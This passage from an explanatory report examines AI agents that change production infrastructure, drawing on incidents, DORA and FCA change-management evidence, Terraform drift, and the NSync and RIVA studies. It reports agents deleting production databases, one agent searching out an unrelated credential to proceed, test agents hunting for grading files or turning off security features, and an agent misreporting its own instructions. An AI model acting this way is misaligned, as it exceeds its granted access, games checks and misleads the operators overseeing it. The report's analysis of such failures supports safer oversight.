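The site was a personal project. The developer could restore most of the information from backups and other copies but had to rebuild parts of the site. The agent's messages survived because the developer published them. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, describes the same incident but relies on the same developer's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

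On the day Antipov's report appeared, Prisma published Madden (2026), *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, which announced that Prisma 8 would have no reset command or shadow database and that its migrations would verify every step. Prisma also acknowledged that its `prisma db push` command deletes any data that no longer fits the declared structure. Removing such hazards protects developers who have given their agents too much access, but an agent that can change the database's structure can still delete a table without using Prisma.

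### Human mistakes of the same kind

People have caused similar damage with one command. On February 28, 2017, an Amazon engineer working on S3, the company's storage service, ran a command to remove a few servers from a billing system. According to Amazon's public account, the engineer was authorized to do this and was following an established procedure, but mistyped one input. The command removed far more servers than intended, including some that two other parts of S3 needed. S3 was down in Amazon's Northern Virginia region for about four hours, and many websites that stored files there also failed.

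As in the agent incidents, the command could affect much more than the task required, and other systems depended on what it removed. Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum capacity. These limits apply whether a person or an agent runs the command.

Earlier in 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab made a mistake even more like the one at PocketOS. According to Vivian Voss, the engineer deleted about 300 GB from the main database, thinking the command was running on another server. Only the hostname on the screen distinguished the two servers. The engineer stopped the command within seconds, but one backup after another turned out not to work. GitLab recovered from a copy that someone had made for unrelated work about six hours before the deletion. Restoring the service took about 18 hours,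 and GitLab permanently lost the data from those six hours, including about 700 new user accounts.

Abdelwahab argues that agents are still more dangerous than people because a person knows that production and staging are different and stops to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going. The incidents only partly support this. GitLab's engineer confused two servers, and the agent that emptied the Prisma user's database did stop and report the damage.

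The PocketOS agent's search for another credential is better evidence of a difference between agents and engineers. An engineer who lacked a password for a test system would probably have asked a colleague before using a token from an unrelated file. Bell suggests that the difference arises partly because developers train agents to complete tasks. In his example, an agent has to remove a file of secrets from a code repository's history. If the agent says it isn't confident enough to proceed, which is safe on a real system, a benchmark gives it no more credit than if it had destroyed the repository, which would be a disaster.

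### Why incident counts give no failure rate

These incidents show how agents can cause damage, but not how often they do. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of jobs that agents completed without trouble, and hardly anyone reports routine successes such as adding the right firewall rule. Failures can attract wide attention, as Crane's post about his database did, with more than 6.8 million views within days.

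Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public reports on AI agents and similar systems from 2022 to September 2026, and they warn that their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates. In 92 of the records, a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures (95%) did real harm. Near misses are much less likely to become public, so the 95% doesn't measure how often such failures do harm in general. The registry also can't show how well safeguards work, because companies seldom report a safeguard that held, and for 390 of the records the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed.

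The registry data can't settle whether requiring a person's approval helps prevent harm. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about agents that needed approval. This comparison could easily mislead a company, because 23 of the 25 approval records describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, usually without hurting anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for differences in how cases became public, the shares were 45% for autonomous agents and 41% for those needing approval. Even the adjusted figure for approval depends on very few cases of actual failure.

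The security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, about twice as many as in the registry. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* calls the cases alarming, and Cyera sells products meant to prevent them. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer also sells agent security products. The two counts could differ because the researchers searched different places or defined a case differently. More importantly, the count alone doesn't show how often agents cause damage, since 188 cases would be about one in 5,300 sessions if agents ran a million sessions, but one in 5.3 million if they ran a billion.

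Gao and colleagues tested agents on repairing damaged systems. They reviewed logs of 16,511 commands from 515 attempts and flagged 27 commands as risky. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for the test's grading files. Two others turned off a security feature across a seven-machine system to get around a single faulty profile. The remaining three were destructive and included deleting live copies of a database's data.

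Three destructive commands in 16,511 is about one in 5,500, or roughly one every 170 attempts, since the agents ran an average of 32 commands per attempt. The true rate could be higher, because a language model did the review and the records don't show that it examined every command. It could also be lower in ordinary work, since these agents had full administrator rights and were repairing serious faults. A company would still have to consider what each command could reach, because deleting a scratch file and deleting PocketOS's production volume would each count as one command.

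## Does approving changes in advance make them safer?

Amazon responded to the December 2025 outage partly by making peer review mandatory for production access, and many companies add an approval step after a bad change. Research on human teams gives this only limited support. Surveys have found no sign that approval from outside the team reduces failures, though they can't rule out a benefit. Agents can also produce far more changes than people can carefully review. The case for small changes and automated checks is stronger, and it applies whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

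### What the DORA surveys found

Much of the evidence comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys software professionals about how their teams work and how well their releases go. It grew out of an earlier series of surveys and joined Google Cloud in 2018.

Researchers have repeatedly studied the change advisory board, a group outside the team that approves or rejects proposed changes to production systems. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which surveyed more than 9,200 people, found that companies that required outside approval delivered changes more slowly. They recovered from failures no faster, and the effect on the number of failed changes was negligible. Teams that relied on peer review, in which colleagues check each other's work, performed better overall.

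DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, so a company can benefit from explaining its process better even if it keeps the board.

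The researchers also tested one way approvals might do harm. If each release has to wait for a board, teams release less often and put more changes into each one, which makes failure more likely. The survey data supported this theory.

Part of that link is arithmetic. Suppose a team makes 100 changes and 2% of them are faulty. If it releases them one at a time, about two of the 100 releases fail. If it holds them for a weekly board meeting and releases them in ten batches of ten, each release has an 18% chance of containing a faulty change (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The change failure rate is about nine times as high, although the team has made the same number of mistakes. Large releases also do real harm, because engineers have to work out which change caused a fault, and changes that work separately may conflict.

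DORA recommends that a teammate approve each change during development and that automated tests check it. This can meet the common legal requirement that nobody approve their own change. Teams can add automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

### What the surveys can't show

The figure of 2.6 reflects speed as well as failures, so it is not a failure rate. DORA grouped respondents by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they restored service, and how many changes failed. Waiting for a board directly worsens the first two measures, so a slow team can end up in the lowest group even if its changes are no riskier than other teams'.

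The evidence for peer review has a similar weakness. Peer review was one of the top five predictors of performance in the 2014 survey, but the researchers had dropped the change failure rate from their performance score because it didn't correlate with the other measures. The change failure rate also wasn't strongly correlated with any specific practice, including automated testing and version control, so the survey is weak evidence that approval boards don't prevent failures.

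The surveys also cannot establish cause and effect. They compare companies at a single point in time, and a company may have set up its board because its changes kept failing. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and it says the sample is probably limited to organizations that already know about DevOps, the practice of combining software development and operations. Respondents also reported their own teams' performance.

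Later versions of the finding are stronger than the original. In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, three of the researchers wrote that approval by an outside body was "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). The book links outside approval to slower recovery, whereas the 2014 report found no effect on recovery times. The 2019 report says that earlier research found heavyweight approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavyweight approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since the next paragraph says the researchers found no evidence of such a benefit.

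### A million changes at financial firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data on failures because it examined records of actual changes. Its 2021 review covered more than a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, and it also drew on questionnaires and workshops. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), 98.4% of the changes caused no incident. Changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers, but 24% of all incidents that firms classed as high severity.

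Major changes were the riskiest. The law firm Pinsent Masons puts their failure rate at 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Workshop participants blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them up, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

However, major changes caused only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents that the FCA attributed to changes. Roughly four in five came from changes that firms hadn't classed as major, which a board reviewing only major changes would never have seen. The published figures don't match exactly, since 1.6% of a million changes would be 16,000 incidents, but the discrepancy is too small to affect this point.

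The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements. Governance covers much more than a board's approval, including who is responsible for a change and how the firm manages risk. Firms with long-standing arrangements may also have had more experienced staff or more stable systems. Even so, the result is a reason not to read DORA's findings as an argument against having any formal process.

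Firms that released smaller changes more often had higher success rates, as did those that used more automation. This agrees with DORA's theory about large releases and comes from a different kind of data. But firms that rely heavily on old technology find it harder to release often, and the FCA linked old technology to more failed changes, so old technology may explain part of the difference.

A separate survey, Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, also found that the firms with the most effective change management had more automated testing and much less manual approval. Puppet sells automation software, so it has an interest in this result.

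Supporters of direct operation might point out that the FCA also found emergency changes slightly less likely to fail than ordinary ones. The FCA wasn't sure why. It suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident was already open. If one was open, staff may have recorded any new fault under it, which would make emergency changes look safer than they were.

### What a 90% approval rate means

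The FCA found that change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards didn't reject a single change in 2019. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". It also suggested that boards may work more like flight control, coordinating changes so that they don't collide. Johnston goes further, calling the boards "risk theatre" in an article for Kosli, which sells software for automating compliance.

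A high approval rate is only weak evidence of lax review. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and 38 of them would cause an incident, in line with the 3.8% failure rate. A board with perfect foresight would reject those 38 and approve the other 962, an approval rate of 96%. A board that rejected 100 changes would turn down at least 62 harmless ones.

The share of bad proposals could be higher, because the FCA counted failures among changes that went ahead, after boards had stopped or improved some proposals. Boards may also prevent failures without rejecting anything, if engineers fix or withdraw weak proposals because they expect the board to question them.

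A board that approves everything without reading it would produce the same figures. To tell the difference, a company could record how often the board's questions led to a correction. It could also submit a few deliberately flawed proposals, count how many the board caught, and withdraw the rest before anyone carried them out. The same test would work for an engineer who approves nearly every request an agent makes.

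### AI-assisted delivery from 2024 to 2026

DORA's surveys now also cover AI. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput (how many changes reach production, and how fast) and 7.2% higher instability (the change failure rate combined with the share of releases made only to repair an incident). DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 respondents, found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability.

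The effect sizes from the two years aren't comparable. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 results use standardized effects, which measure differences relative to the spread of the answers.

DORA tested whether a company that releases faster can tolerate more failures if it also repairs them faster. It found no evidence that AI adoption weakened the harm from instability.

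The 2025 report notes in a footnote that its figures compare people and do not prove that AI caused the differences. DORA's own summaries are worded less carefully. For example, Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI "improves throughput, but often at the cost of stability" in organizations without a solid foundation. The survey also mostly covers people who used AI through chat and text prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that change production systems.

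DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools, connects the instability to review. It warns that AI can produce code fast enough to overwhelm manual review and that change approval has to scale with the volume. Developers also spend time checking code that looks right but may not be, which the report calls a "verification tax". The report treats the rise in instability as a temporary effect of adopting AI. That may be true, but instability was higher among heavier AI users in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

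In the 2026 report, DORA demonstrates its calculator with a hypothetical company that goes from 50 releases a year with a 5% failure rate to 56 releases with a 6% failure rate. If each failure takes four hours to fix and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, the yearly cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. DORA made up these inputs and tells companies to substitute their own, so the example isn't evidence that AI raises failure rates by one percentage point.

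Other numbers that appear alongside DORA's come from companies that sell software to engineering teams. For example, Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says that developers using AI merged 98% more pull requests. That figure comes from Faros' own data on more than 10,000 developers, not from DORA.

### How many changes reviewers have to read

Other reports point to a growing volume of code. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases to cope with the increase. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) says that AI now writes more than half of merged code and raises concerns about pull request size and failure rates. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) covers an October 2026 report by the software company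 JetBrains, in which teams described pressure on reviews. These reports describe software in general, of which infrastructure code is a small part.

Reviewers don't gain extra hours when agents write more code. The table shows how long an engineer with two hours a day for review could spend on each change if they read all of them, or only the riskiest tenth.

| Changes a day | Time for each, reading all | Time for each, reading the riskiest tenth |
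|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 100 | 72 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 400 | 18 seconds | 3 minutes |

Sorting changes by risk helps a lot, but at 400 changes a day the engineer still has only three minutes for each risky one. The company then has to let changes wait, find more reviewers or accept shallower reviews.

When reviewers rush because there are more changes to check, the number of faulty changes they miss can grow faster than the total number of changes. If 2% of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of those, they miss 10. If the number of changes doubles and hurried reviewers catch only a quarter of the faulty ones, they miss 30. These catch rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

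Agents can do some of the reading, but they can't yet fully replace a careful person. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, even agents that opened every file missed about a third of the planted defects. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the agent that wrote the change may also repeat that agent's mistakes.

### Approving by habit

Reviewers have little reason to stay alert if almost every request is harmless. At the FCA's overall rate of 1.6%, about one change in 60 would cause an incident. Someone who approved every change without reading it would still be right more than 98% of the time, and might conclude that their judgement was good.

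Frequent prompts make the problem worse. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they first tried a repair. If an engineer had to approve every command, they might well be clicking "yes" automatically by the time the first potentially damaging one arrived. Microsoft's Azure agent avoids this by running read commands immediately and, in its default mode, asking for approval only for changes.

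Another drawback of approving each command separately is that the engineer sees only one step at a time. Deleting a server may be disastrous unless the agent has already saved a copy of it, and the delete command looks the same either way. With a Terraform plan, the engineer makes one decision about the complete list of proposed changes.

A list of planned changes can help even a hurried reader. In the DataTalks.Club incident, Alexey Grigorev canceled the first apply because the list of new resources was suspiciously long. This is only one case, but taking a minute to confirm the later list of deletions, a step that automatic approval skipped, would have been worthwhile.

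### What carries over to agents

None of the DORA or FCA results compares changes made by agents with changes made by people. Whether the results apply to agents depends on why each practice works.

Small changes help because they are easier to understand and reverse, whoever writes them. Agents can also split up a large change with little effort. But several small changes can have a combined effect that nobody has reviewed. For example, one pull request might let every address on a "partners" list reach the payments service, and another might add a whole office network to the list. Each looks reasonable by itself, so someone also has to check the combined result.

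Automated checks take about the same effort per change at 400 changes a day as at 20, and their accuracy doesn't drop as the volume grows. A rule that rejects any firewall change admitting more than one address would catch `203.0.113.0/24` every time, whether an agent or an engineer wrote it. To catch a single wrong address, the rule would also need a list of the partners' servers. Automated checks find only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for, so a person still needs to read unusual changes.

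Matching review to risk makes sense for agents too. DORA currently advises teams to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny and warns against putting every change through the same process. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since one line can open the payments port to the internet. Better indicators are whether the change deletes data, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many systems share the changed file. The pipeline should check these, because an agent that rates its own changes might underestimate the risk.

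The findings on outside boards are harder to apply to agents. DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and a board that meets once a week can't approve a change an agent needs to make at 3 a.m. But DORA still sees a role for boards in coordinating teams and making decisions that weigh business risk. For example, a board can decide once whether agents may change the payments system at all, instead of reviewing each firewall change.

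DORA also advises companies to make their normal process fast enough for emergencies. In the payments example, a second engineer would need to be able to read a one-rule plan within minutes of waking up. The engineer can compare the address in the plan with the one in the partner's message, which is a useful check because the message didn't come from the agent. If the pull request contains only the agent's explanation, the engineer can confirm that the rule matches the explanation but not that the address belongs to the partner.

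## What happens when live systems no longer match their code?

The firewall rule that the agent added at 3 a.m. exists in AWS but not in the payments company's Terraform files. Depending on how the company wrote those files, the next `terraform apply` will either delete the rule and cut the partner off, or leave it in place without reporting it. Software can now write much of the missing code from the cloud's activity logs, but it can't yet determine whether the change should stay. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents cause more of this drift than people do.

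### Will the next apply remove the rule?

In Terraform, engineers can list firewall rules inside the block that declares the firewall, or give each rule its own block, as in the running example. *Security Groups in Terraform* (2017) explains that the team behind the British government's GOV.UK website chose separate blocks so that Terraform would change only the affected rule, although the code is more repetitive.

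If the payments company lists its rules inside the firewall's block, Terraform treats that list as complete. The next plan would propose removing the partner's rule, roughly like this:

```
  # aws_security_group.payments will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_security_group" "payments" {
      ~ ingress = [
          - {
              - cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.25/32"]
              - from_port   = 443
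              - protocol    = "tcp"
              - to_port     = 443
              ...
            },
        ]
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The last line shows nothing as destroyed, because Terraform treats the rule as a setting of the firewall rather than a separate resource. A reviewer who reads only that line won't realize the partner is about to lose access. The plan may also appear weeks later, in a pull request that only adds a tag to a server.

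If the company uses separate blocks, an ordinary plan may not show the extra rule. In *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, Khan describes a program that added a rule to a firewall managed by Terraform. The plan didn't show the new rule, although it did show an extra tag on a server. A reply explained that an ordinary plan leaves out outside changes that don't affect what Terraform will do. Firewall rules can come from several places in the code, so Terraform's AWS provider probably doesn't treat an extra one as a mistake.

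Khan's rule did appear when he ran the plan with the `-refresh-only` option, which lists differences between the state file and the live system. But according to HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*, a completed apply saves the live settings to the state file. The state file then contains the rule too, so a refresh-only plan no longer reports a difference. An auditor therefore can't take "No changes" as proof that the code describes the firewall, and should compare the code with AWS's own list of rules.

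### Adding the rule to the code

If the agent proposed only the missing Terraform block the next morning, Terraform would plan to create the rule, because nothing in the state file connects the block to the rule that already exists. AWS would then reject the request as a duplicate. HashiCorp gives an example of this error on its support site and says that someone had probably changed the rules by hand.

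An engineer first has to import the existing rule, which links it to the new block:

```
terraform import aws_security_group_rule.partner_https \
    sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890_ingress_tcp_443_443_203.0.113.25/32
```

The long identifier combines the firewall's ID, the direction of the traffic, the protocol, the port range and the address. The agent also has to follow the style of the existing code. If the firewall's block already lists its rules and the agent adds the partner's rule in a separate block, the two conflict, and successive applies may keep removing the rule and adding it back.

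### Resources that Terraform never managed

Terraform can detect even less about a resource that someone created without it. In HashiCorp's drift tutorial, the user creates a new firewall from the command line, opens port 8080 to the whole internet, and attaches the firewall to a server that Terraform manages. A refresh-only plan shows that the new firewall's ID has been added to the server's list of firewalls, but it doesn't show the open port. If the user had attached the firewall to a server that Terraform didn't manage, the plan would have shown nothing.

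The tutorial also contains a mistake that an agent could easily make. The command that attaches the new firewall replaces the server's whole list of firewalls, so it removes the one that let administrators log in. To restore access, the user has to list both firewalls in the code and run an ordinary apply, because importing the new firewall isn't enough.

Some commercial products find unmanaged resources by scanning an entire cloud account. Yang and colleagues, who developed a reconciliation system called NSync, point out that these scans require constant API calls across every region and resource type, and delay detection.

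### Divergent, convergent and congruent systems

Administrators had the same problem with individual computers long before they had cloud firewalls. Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, divided methods of managing computers into three categories:

- **Divergent:** machines drift away from their intended configuration, often because people change them by hand.
- **Convergent:** a tool checks part of each machine and corrects any differences it finds.
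- **Congruent:** every machine fully matches a complete description, apart from user data.

They suggest a quick test for divergence, which is to ask how staff change live machines, how the same changes get into new machines, and how they reach machines that were down at the time. If the answers differ, the systems have probably diverged. The payments company would fail this test because the agent changed the live firewall directly, and nothing will add the rule to a new firewall in a backup region.

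When a company uses Terraform, its systems are usually convergent at best, because the code covers only part of them. Traugott and Brown warn that nobody can tell when convergence is complete, because a difference in an unmanaged file may do no harm until a later change depends on that file.

"Why Order Matters" (Traugott and Brown, 2002) mainly argues that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to make the same changes to both in the same order. A later change may overwrite part of an earlier one, so making the same two changes in reverse order can produce a different machine. The tool that makes the changes also runs on the machine it is changing, so one change can affect how the next one works. Testing every order is impractical, since eight changes have 40,320 possible orders, which would take 4.6 years to test at an hour each.

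In one example, an administrator wanted to empty a directory that normally gave access to the developers' source code. The administrator planned to disconnect the source code, empty the directory and reconnect it. The disconnection failed, and after responding to a pager, the administrator ran the deletion with the source code still connected. There was no recent backup. An agent can make the same mistake if it carries on after a failed command.

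If an agent has altered a server with hundreds of one-off commands, the theory predicts that nobody can reliably reproduce the server or test a change on a copy without a full record of the commands in order. Reversing one command may not restore the earlier state either, because later commands may have depended on it. The company can rebuild the server from scratch or use a convergent tool to regain partial control.

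Traugott and Brown's tool kept a journal of every change to a machine and replayed it to build a replacement. An agent's transcripts could serve the same purpose if they covered every session and nobody else had changed the server. Even then, a replay could fail. Traugott and Brown sometimes couldn't rebuild a machine from the same package list a few weeks later because the public package servers had moved to newer versions.

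The theory applies less well to cloud resources. Adding firewall rules for two partners gives the same result in either order, and Terraform doesn't run on the firewall. But order matters if one of the commands deletes every rule that isn't on an old list.

Traugott and Brown call their argument a thought experiment, not a proof, and it favours the tool they built. Burgess, who created the convergent tool CFEngine, lists ordered control among the myths of system administration in *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*. He calls it fragile because the result depends on the machine's starting state. Traugott and Brown's paper still influenced practitioners. In *Thoughts on systems management methods*, Kauhaus describes reading it as a career-changing moment and discusses a later move to NixOS, a version of Linux that builds the whole system from a written description.

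### Why engineers bypass the code

Yang and colleagues interviewed a major cloud provider and describe three common reasons for changing a system without updating its code:

- During an incident, engineers need a fix immediately, so they run a prepared script or call the cloud's API.
- When tuning performance, they may try many settings, and editing and deploying code for each one is slow.
- When debugging, they turn on extra logging or create temporary dashboards, which infrastructure code supports poorly.

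Drift occurs if nobody updates the code afterwards. The interviews don't show how often each reason applies. HashiCorp lists other causes, such as experiments that teams later promote to production and newly acquired teams whose cloud accounts never used Terraform.

Agents write infrastructure code so quickly that convenience is now a poor reason to tune performance by changing live systems directly. Engineers will still want to make direct changes during an incident, because code review takes as long as before.

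### When reverting a change does harm

Many direct changes are deliberate, so a company that automatically reverts drift can restart an outage. *Event-Driven IaC Operations with Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026) gives an example from a staged demonstration for Microsoft. An on-call engineer responds to a slow application by moving it to a larger hosting plan, which raises the cost from about $13 to $73 a month. The engineer also downgrades an encryption setting and adds some tags. A nightly Terraform plan finds these differences, but applying it would return the application to the smaller hosting plan before anyone had fixed the underlying bug.

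Microsoft's agent checked the activity log and the application's performance data, then recommended restoring the encryption setting at once but keeping the larger plan until the bug was fixed. This was good advice, but Suri had told the agent never to revert a change that was holding off an incident, so the demonstration shows only that the agent could apply that rule. Someone also has to put the larger plan in the code, or the next apply will undo it.

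The agent then reviewed its own instructions and reported that they didn't warn against reverting such changes, although by Suri's own description they already did. Suri presents this review as the agent improving itself, but an auditor should treat it as another report that needs checking.

### How NSync updates the code

NSync, which Yang and colleagues described in October 2025, tries to bring the code up to date after a direct change. It starts from the cloud's activity logs. For the partner's rule, it would work like this:

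1. **Read the logs.** NSync collects the API calls from CloudTrail, including calls that created resources Terraform doesn't know about.
2. **Filter out noise.** It discards calls that only read information, keeps only the successful call when there were several attempts, and removes details such as timestamps. In the largest test project, an average case had 3,736 logged events, of which about eight changed anything.
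3. **Label the changes.** A language model marks each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. The call that added the partner's rule is named `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, but the model should label it as an update to an existing firewall.
4. **Infer the intended result.** NSync groups the calls by resource and works out what remains. If someone attached a disk and then detached it, the two calls cancel out. NSync doesn't rely on the order of CloudTrail's entries.
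5. **Edit the code.** An agent finds the relevant Terraform files and writes the missing rule, along with an instruction to import it.
6. **Check the edit.** The agent uses read-only tools to look for remaining differences and to review its own edits, then revises the code if necessary. It never applies the code to the live system.

An ordinary Terraform plan is a poor guide for this work because it shows how to make the live system match the old code. A general agent that relied on such plans sometimes decided to apply the old code, which would have undone the change it was supposed to record. NSync's drift report instead lists the resources that differ and where to find them in the code. On one test project, NSync's success rate within three tries fell from 0.98 to 0.60 without this report, and from 0.98 to 0.81 without the self-review.

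For each project, NSync also keeps notes from successful repairs. One note records that Terraform and AWS use different names for the setting that disables a scheduled rule.

### The test on 372 cases

The researchers tested NSync on five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources each. They took most of the changes from AWS's own operating procedures, such as turning on monitoring for servers. To know the right answer in advance, they wrote an altered version of each project's code and deployed it from a separate workspace. The original code then no longer matched the cloud, and NSync had to correct the code.

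The NSync paper compared NSync with a general agent that could edit files and run shell commands. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models might well do better.

| System | Correct on the first try | Correct within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| NSync without saved notes | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| NSync | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The first-try result is a better guide to unattended use, because a company with real drift has no known answer to help it pick the correct patch out of three. On the first try, about one patch in five was wrong. Results also varied by project, from 0.65 for a web service to 0.90 for a network with a simple file structure.

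### What NSync's errors would mean for an audit

Most of the errors that remained after three tries involved importing resources. In one case, the agent reversed the two parts of an identifier, which should have been a log's name followed by a filter's name. The code described the resource correctly, but Terraform couldn't link that description to the real resource.

An auditor who read only the file would wrongly conclude that Terraform managed the resource. The plan would be more informative, because it would show either a failed import or a proposal to create the resource again. If someone removed the failed import and applied the code anyway, AWS would reject a duplicate firewall rule but might create a second server and charge for both.

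Even a correct patch can mislead an auditor, because NSync treats every change as one to keep. If the agent had mistakenly let in `203.0.113.0/24`, NSync would add that whole range to the code. The mistake would then look intentional, and later plans would preserve it. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work, so a person still has to review each patch against the original request.

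The patch also doesn't record who made the change or when. NSync removes timestamps and account details during filtering because they aren't needed to write the code. Its "intent" is only a summary of the resulting change and doesn't include the reason for it. If the agent opened the port to the whole internet for ten minutes and then closed it, the corrected code would not show this. A company that uses NSync should therefore keep the CloudTrail entries and link them to the patch.

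### Using agents to look for drift

Detecting these differences can produce more alerts than engineers will read. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents tfdrift, which sorts differences into four levels of risk by resource type and the setting that changed. On more than 150 AWS workspaces, filtering by severity cut the number of alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the changes relevant to security. At those rates, engineers facing 1,000 alerts, 100 of them relevant to security, would read 270 and miss six of the 100.

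Agents can investigate differences in more depth, but they may mistake a broken tool for drift. If a faulty command returns an empty list of firewall rules, an agent may conclude that someone deleted the rules. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by requiring different checks of the same fact. One agent chooses what to verify, and another writes and runs the checks. For the partner's rule, one check could retrieve the firewall's rules from AWS and another could test a connection from the partner's server.

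The researchers compared RIVA with a single agent on fault-finding tasks. In some runs, they made the tool that reads logs or the one that reads performance metrics return nothing. Both systems used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows how often each system completed the tasks correctly.

| System | Working tools | Broken log tool | Broken metrics tool |
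|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a broken tool, RIVA averaged 50.0% and the single agent 27.3%. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. However, the version with one check also divided the work and did no better than the single agent, so the extra check probably matters more. RIVA also scored higher with broken tools than with working ones, which suggests small differences in these figures mean little.

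Requiring three checks made RIVA fail every task. The test environment didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, so the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. A company that sets a similar rule should let the agent report an uncertain result when it can't find another check.

The study provides little evidence of how well agents detect drift in real infrastructure code. Its tasks came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark where agents find and explain faults in running applications. The researchers call the benchmark too restrictive to test RIVA fully. For a setting declared in the code, Terraform's own comparison is cheaper and more predictable. Agents are likely to be more useful for finding out why a setting changed or investigating resources that Terraform doesn't manage.

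### How common is drift, and do agents increase it?

The best available data measure how often people bypass code, but not how often this causes drift. The monitoring company Datadog (2024) found that at least 38% of organizations using AWS had deployed workloads or taken sensitive actions by hand in a production console within a 14-day period. Mooney, also writing for Datadog, reports that 80% used at least one infrastructure code tool. If both figures cover the same organizations, at least 18% did both, since the two shares add up to 118%. Manual changes would not leave drift, however, if engineers updated the code afterwards or changed only systems that the code never covered.

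Firefly, which sells drift detection, reports in *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) that a third of survey respondents linked drift to a costly production incident. Nearly 20% had no process for detecting or correcting drift, and only 7% could correct it automatically within an hour. These answers don't show how many resources had drifted.

The evidence that AI makes drift worse also rests on opinion. *AI incidents hit 93% as governance lags, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey of 406 IT and engineering leaders in North America, in which 35% said they were seeing more drift. Many respondents were probably relying on impressions, since only 20% of organizations tracked the error rate of AI-generated changes.

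Spacelift, which sells infrastructure automation software, commissioned the survey behind its *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026). The report lists drift among the results of using AI-written code without review. But bad code doesn't cause drift if Terraform applies it successfully, because the system then matches the code. Direct changes by agents do cause drift, and the survey figures don't separate these changes from unreviewed code.

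Dortort argues that drift is also more likely to go unreported when an agent causes it, because an engineer who changed a setting by hand would probably mention it in a chat or update a ticket. That seems plausible, but Dortort offers no supporting data.

A company could measure the effect itself. It would count the changes in CloudTrail that didn't come from its pipeline, and record how long each one took to reach the code. Multiplying the two gives the average amount of drift:

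```
changes missing from the code  =  direct changes per week  ×  weeks until the code is corrected
```

If engineers make five direct changes a week and take four weeks to add each one to the code, about 20 are missing from the code at any time. If agents make 50 a week but update the code within a day, about seven are missing. Agents could therefore make ten times as many direct changes and still leave less drift, provided their updates are right. If one in five is wrong, as with NSync's first tries, and each wrong one takes four weeks to fix, about 46 changes are missing or wrong at any time.

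## What do auditors and regulators require of a change made by an agent?

A company may also have to explain the 3 a.m. firewall rule to an auditor. The main standards require evidence that the company assessed a change and that someone with authority approved it. None requires infrastructure code, so a change made by direct command can pass an audit. But the company then has to separately produce the evidence that a pull request and pipeline would have created. The standards predate the wide use of agents and don't settle some basic questions, such as whether a prompt counts as an approval.

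### How an auditor tests changes

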